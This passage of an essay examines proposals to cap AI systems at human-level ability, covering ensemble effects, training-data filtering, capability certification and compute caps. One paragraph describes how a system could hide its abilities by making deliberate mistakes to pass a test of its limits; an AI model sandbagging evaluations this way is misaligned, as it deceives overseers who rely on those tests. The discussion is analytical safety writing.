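- As *T* approaches zero, the model always makes the right move.

In effect, the players vote on every move. Most of them blunder now and then, but in different ways, so the vote usually picks a better move than any one of them would. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. They also proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model that keeps the players' randomness can't do better than the best player, because its expected result is an average of the players' expected results.

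The third version didn't surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players make less varied mistakes. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who often makes mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They stress that the method only removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. All their models were rated far below the world champion's rating of about 2800, so even those that surpassed their teachers stayed within the human range.

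The experiment poses a bigger problem for a limit on the combination of abilities. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can also surpass a group of specialists. If one player understands only openings, another understands only endgames, and both otherwise move at random, the most probable move according to a model trained on both players' games will be right in the opening and the endgame. A language model similarly learns from doctors, lawyers and programmers, and can acquire a combination of skills no person has ever had, even if it is no better than the relevant specialist at any of them.

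Keeping a model's noise within the human range would prevent some of this, because a model at a temperature near zero is much more consistent than people. But its operators could regain most of this advantage by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Designers can also remove particular subjects from a system's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered model's improvement over it.

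Much of the remaining skill probably came from general progress in programming and in carrying out long tasks. A model that is good at programming can often identify how programs might fail, even without training on descriptions of attacks. Moonshot has also published the model's weights, so others can train it on the material the company left out.

Filtering seems to work better when the danger depends on specialised facts. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on other subjects. Even 10,000 steps of further training on such material didn't fully restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in a question, so the researchers recommended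 combining filtering with other safeguards.

Filtering leaves most of a model's usefulness intact, which gives companies a good reason to prefer it to a general limit on ability but also means it can't keep a system within the human range.

### Are today's systems humanlike?

A human-range limit makes most sense for a mind that resembles a person's. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that AI systems are unlikely ever to be humanlike overall. They expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman skill at some tasks with failures that hardly anyone would make.

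Current systems fit this description. In November 2026, mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The proof doesn't establish what the system could have done without people, but nobody had proved the conjecture without AI. In February that year, Chilson and Schwitzgebel still listed interpreting everyday scenes and skilled manual work among the things that AI does badly and people find easy.

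They distinguish a system that behaves as people do (outward familiarity) from one that also uses the same mental processes (inward familiarity). Conjecture asks for inward familiarity in its remark about chess. Image-recognition programs can have outward familiarity without it. A program can label ordinary photographs as people would, then mistake a strawberry for a poodle after a change to the picture that no person can see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people don't notice. Because the programs reached the same answers as people by a different method, they also made different mistakes.

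For such a system, "human level" has no clear meaning. Its average score could match a human's because its brilliance at mathematics offset its clumsiness, but weighting the tests differently would change the result. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes the related point that human-level intelligence differs from general intelligence, because people are good at only a particular selection of tasks.

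We can therefore infer little from the evidence on savants, gifted children and genetics about what small changes would do to a language model, because its parts and learning process are so different from those of a human brain. Designers who want to rely on that evidence would have to build a new kind of system and compete with companies that already have working systems.

### What would a certificate require?

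To certify a joint limit, a tester would have to know which combinations of parameters occur in people. For 25 parameters, researchers would need to measure all 25 in the same volunteers, because separate studies of memory and learning speed can't show how often a good memory and fast learning go together. There are 300 pairs to examine and 2,300 combinations of three. Even with 10,000 volunteers, the edge of the human range would remain uncertain. The tester would also need to know how each parameter affects ability, because its distance from the average doesn't measure that effect.

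The next step is to measure the same parameters in the machine. In a brain emulation, neurons and learning rates have direct counterparts. In a language model, the closest counterpart to working memory is the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, which may be a million tokens. If the tester counts this as working memory, the model is far outside the human range of about seven digits. But the tester could instead compare the context window to an open book, which would put the model in much the same position as a person who can read.

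Testing abilities directly avoids that problem. Success on a test proves that a system has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a system fails 300 independent problems of the same kind, the tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% rate would fail them all only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This result applies only to that kind of problem under the conditions of the test, and the system might succeed with better tools or instructions.

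More computing power might also take a system past human limits. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, writes that some models now keep improving when they use more computing power on a task than they did in training, and that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A customer with a large budget could get abilities that the tester never saw.

A system might also hide what it can do. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recall Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that a machine could pass for a person by making deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A machine that imitated human limits would get the same score on a test of those limits as one that really had them.

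Comparing systems with experts is becoming expensive too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, reports that public models now succeed about half the time on some tasks that have checkable answers and take a skilled person up to 27 hours. To compare a model with three experts on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours, a tester would have to pay for 8,100 hours of work, more than four years of a full-time job. The tester would have to repeat much of this whenever the model learned something new.

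If Conjecture's approach worked, engineers would understand every module and might be able to prove that a system lacked some ability, much as they can prove that a pocket calculator can't send email. Nobody can yet do this for a large neural network.

### Pressure to remove the limit

Even a limit that testers could check would cost the system's owner money. A company that slows its system to human speed gets less work from the same chips, and a rival that doesn't can charge less. If the limit is only a setting in the software, the owner can remove it in minutes, and so can anyone who steals the system.

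Mateusz thinks that the largest AI companies aren't interested in bounded systems, but hopes that a safe and profitable one would change their minds. A reader replied that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, because many others would soon be able to build something more powerful. Aguirre therefore wants governments to act. In his plan, China and the United States would each decide that superintelligence was against their interests, and then agree on limits that both could verify. He notes that armies have refrained from creating genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could.

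Limits sometimes survive competition. The European Union requires heavy lorries to have devices that limit their speed, and haulage companies can afford to comply because their competitors must too. A limit on an AI system's abilities would be harder to enforce, because nobody can measure those abilities as easily as an inspector can measure a lorry's speed.

Operations on a chip are easier to check, so the more practical proposals of 2026 concern computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that independent auditors verify how AI companies use their computers, and that the companies move most of their capacity from developing stronger models to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add one year before AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year is too short to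 prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.
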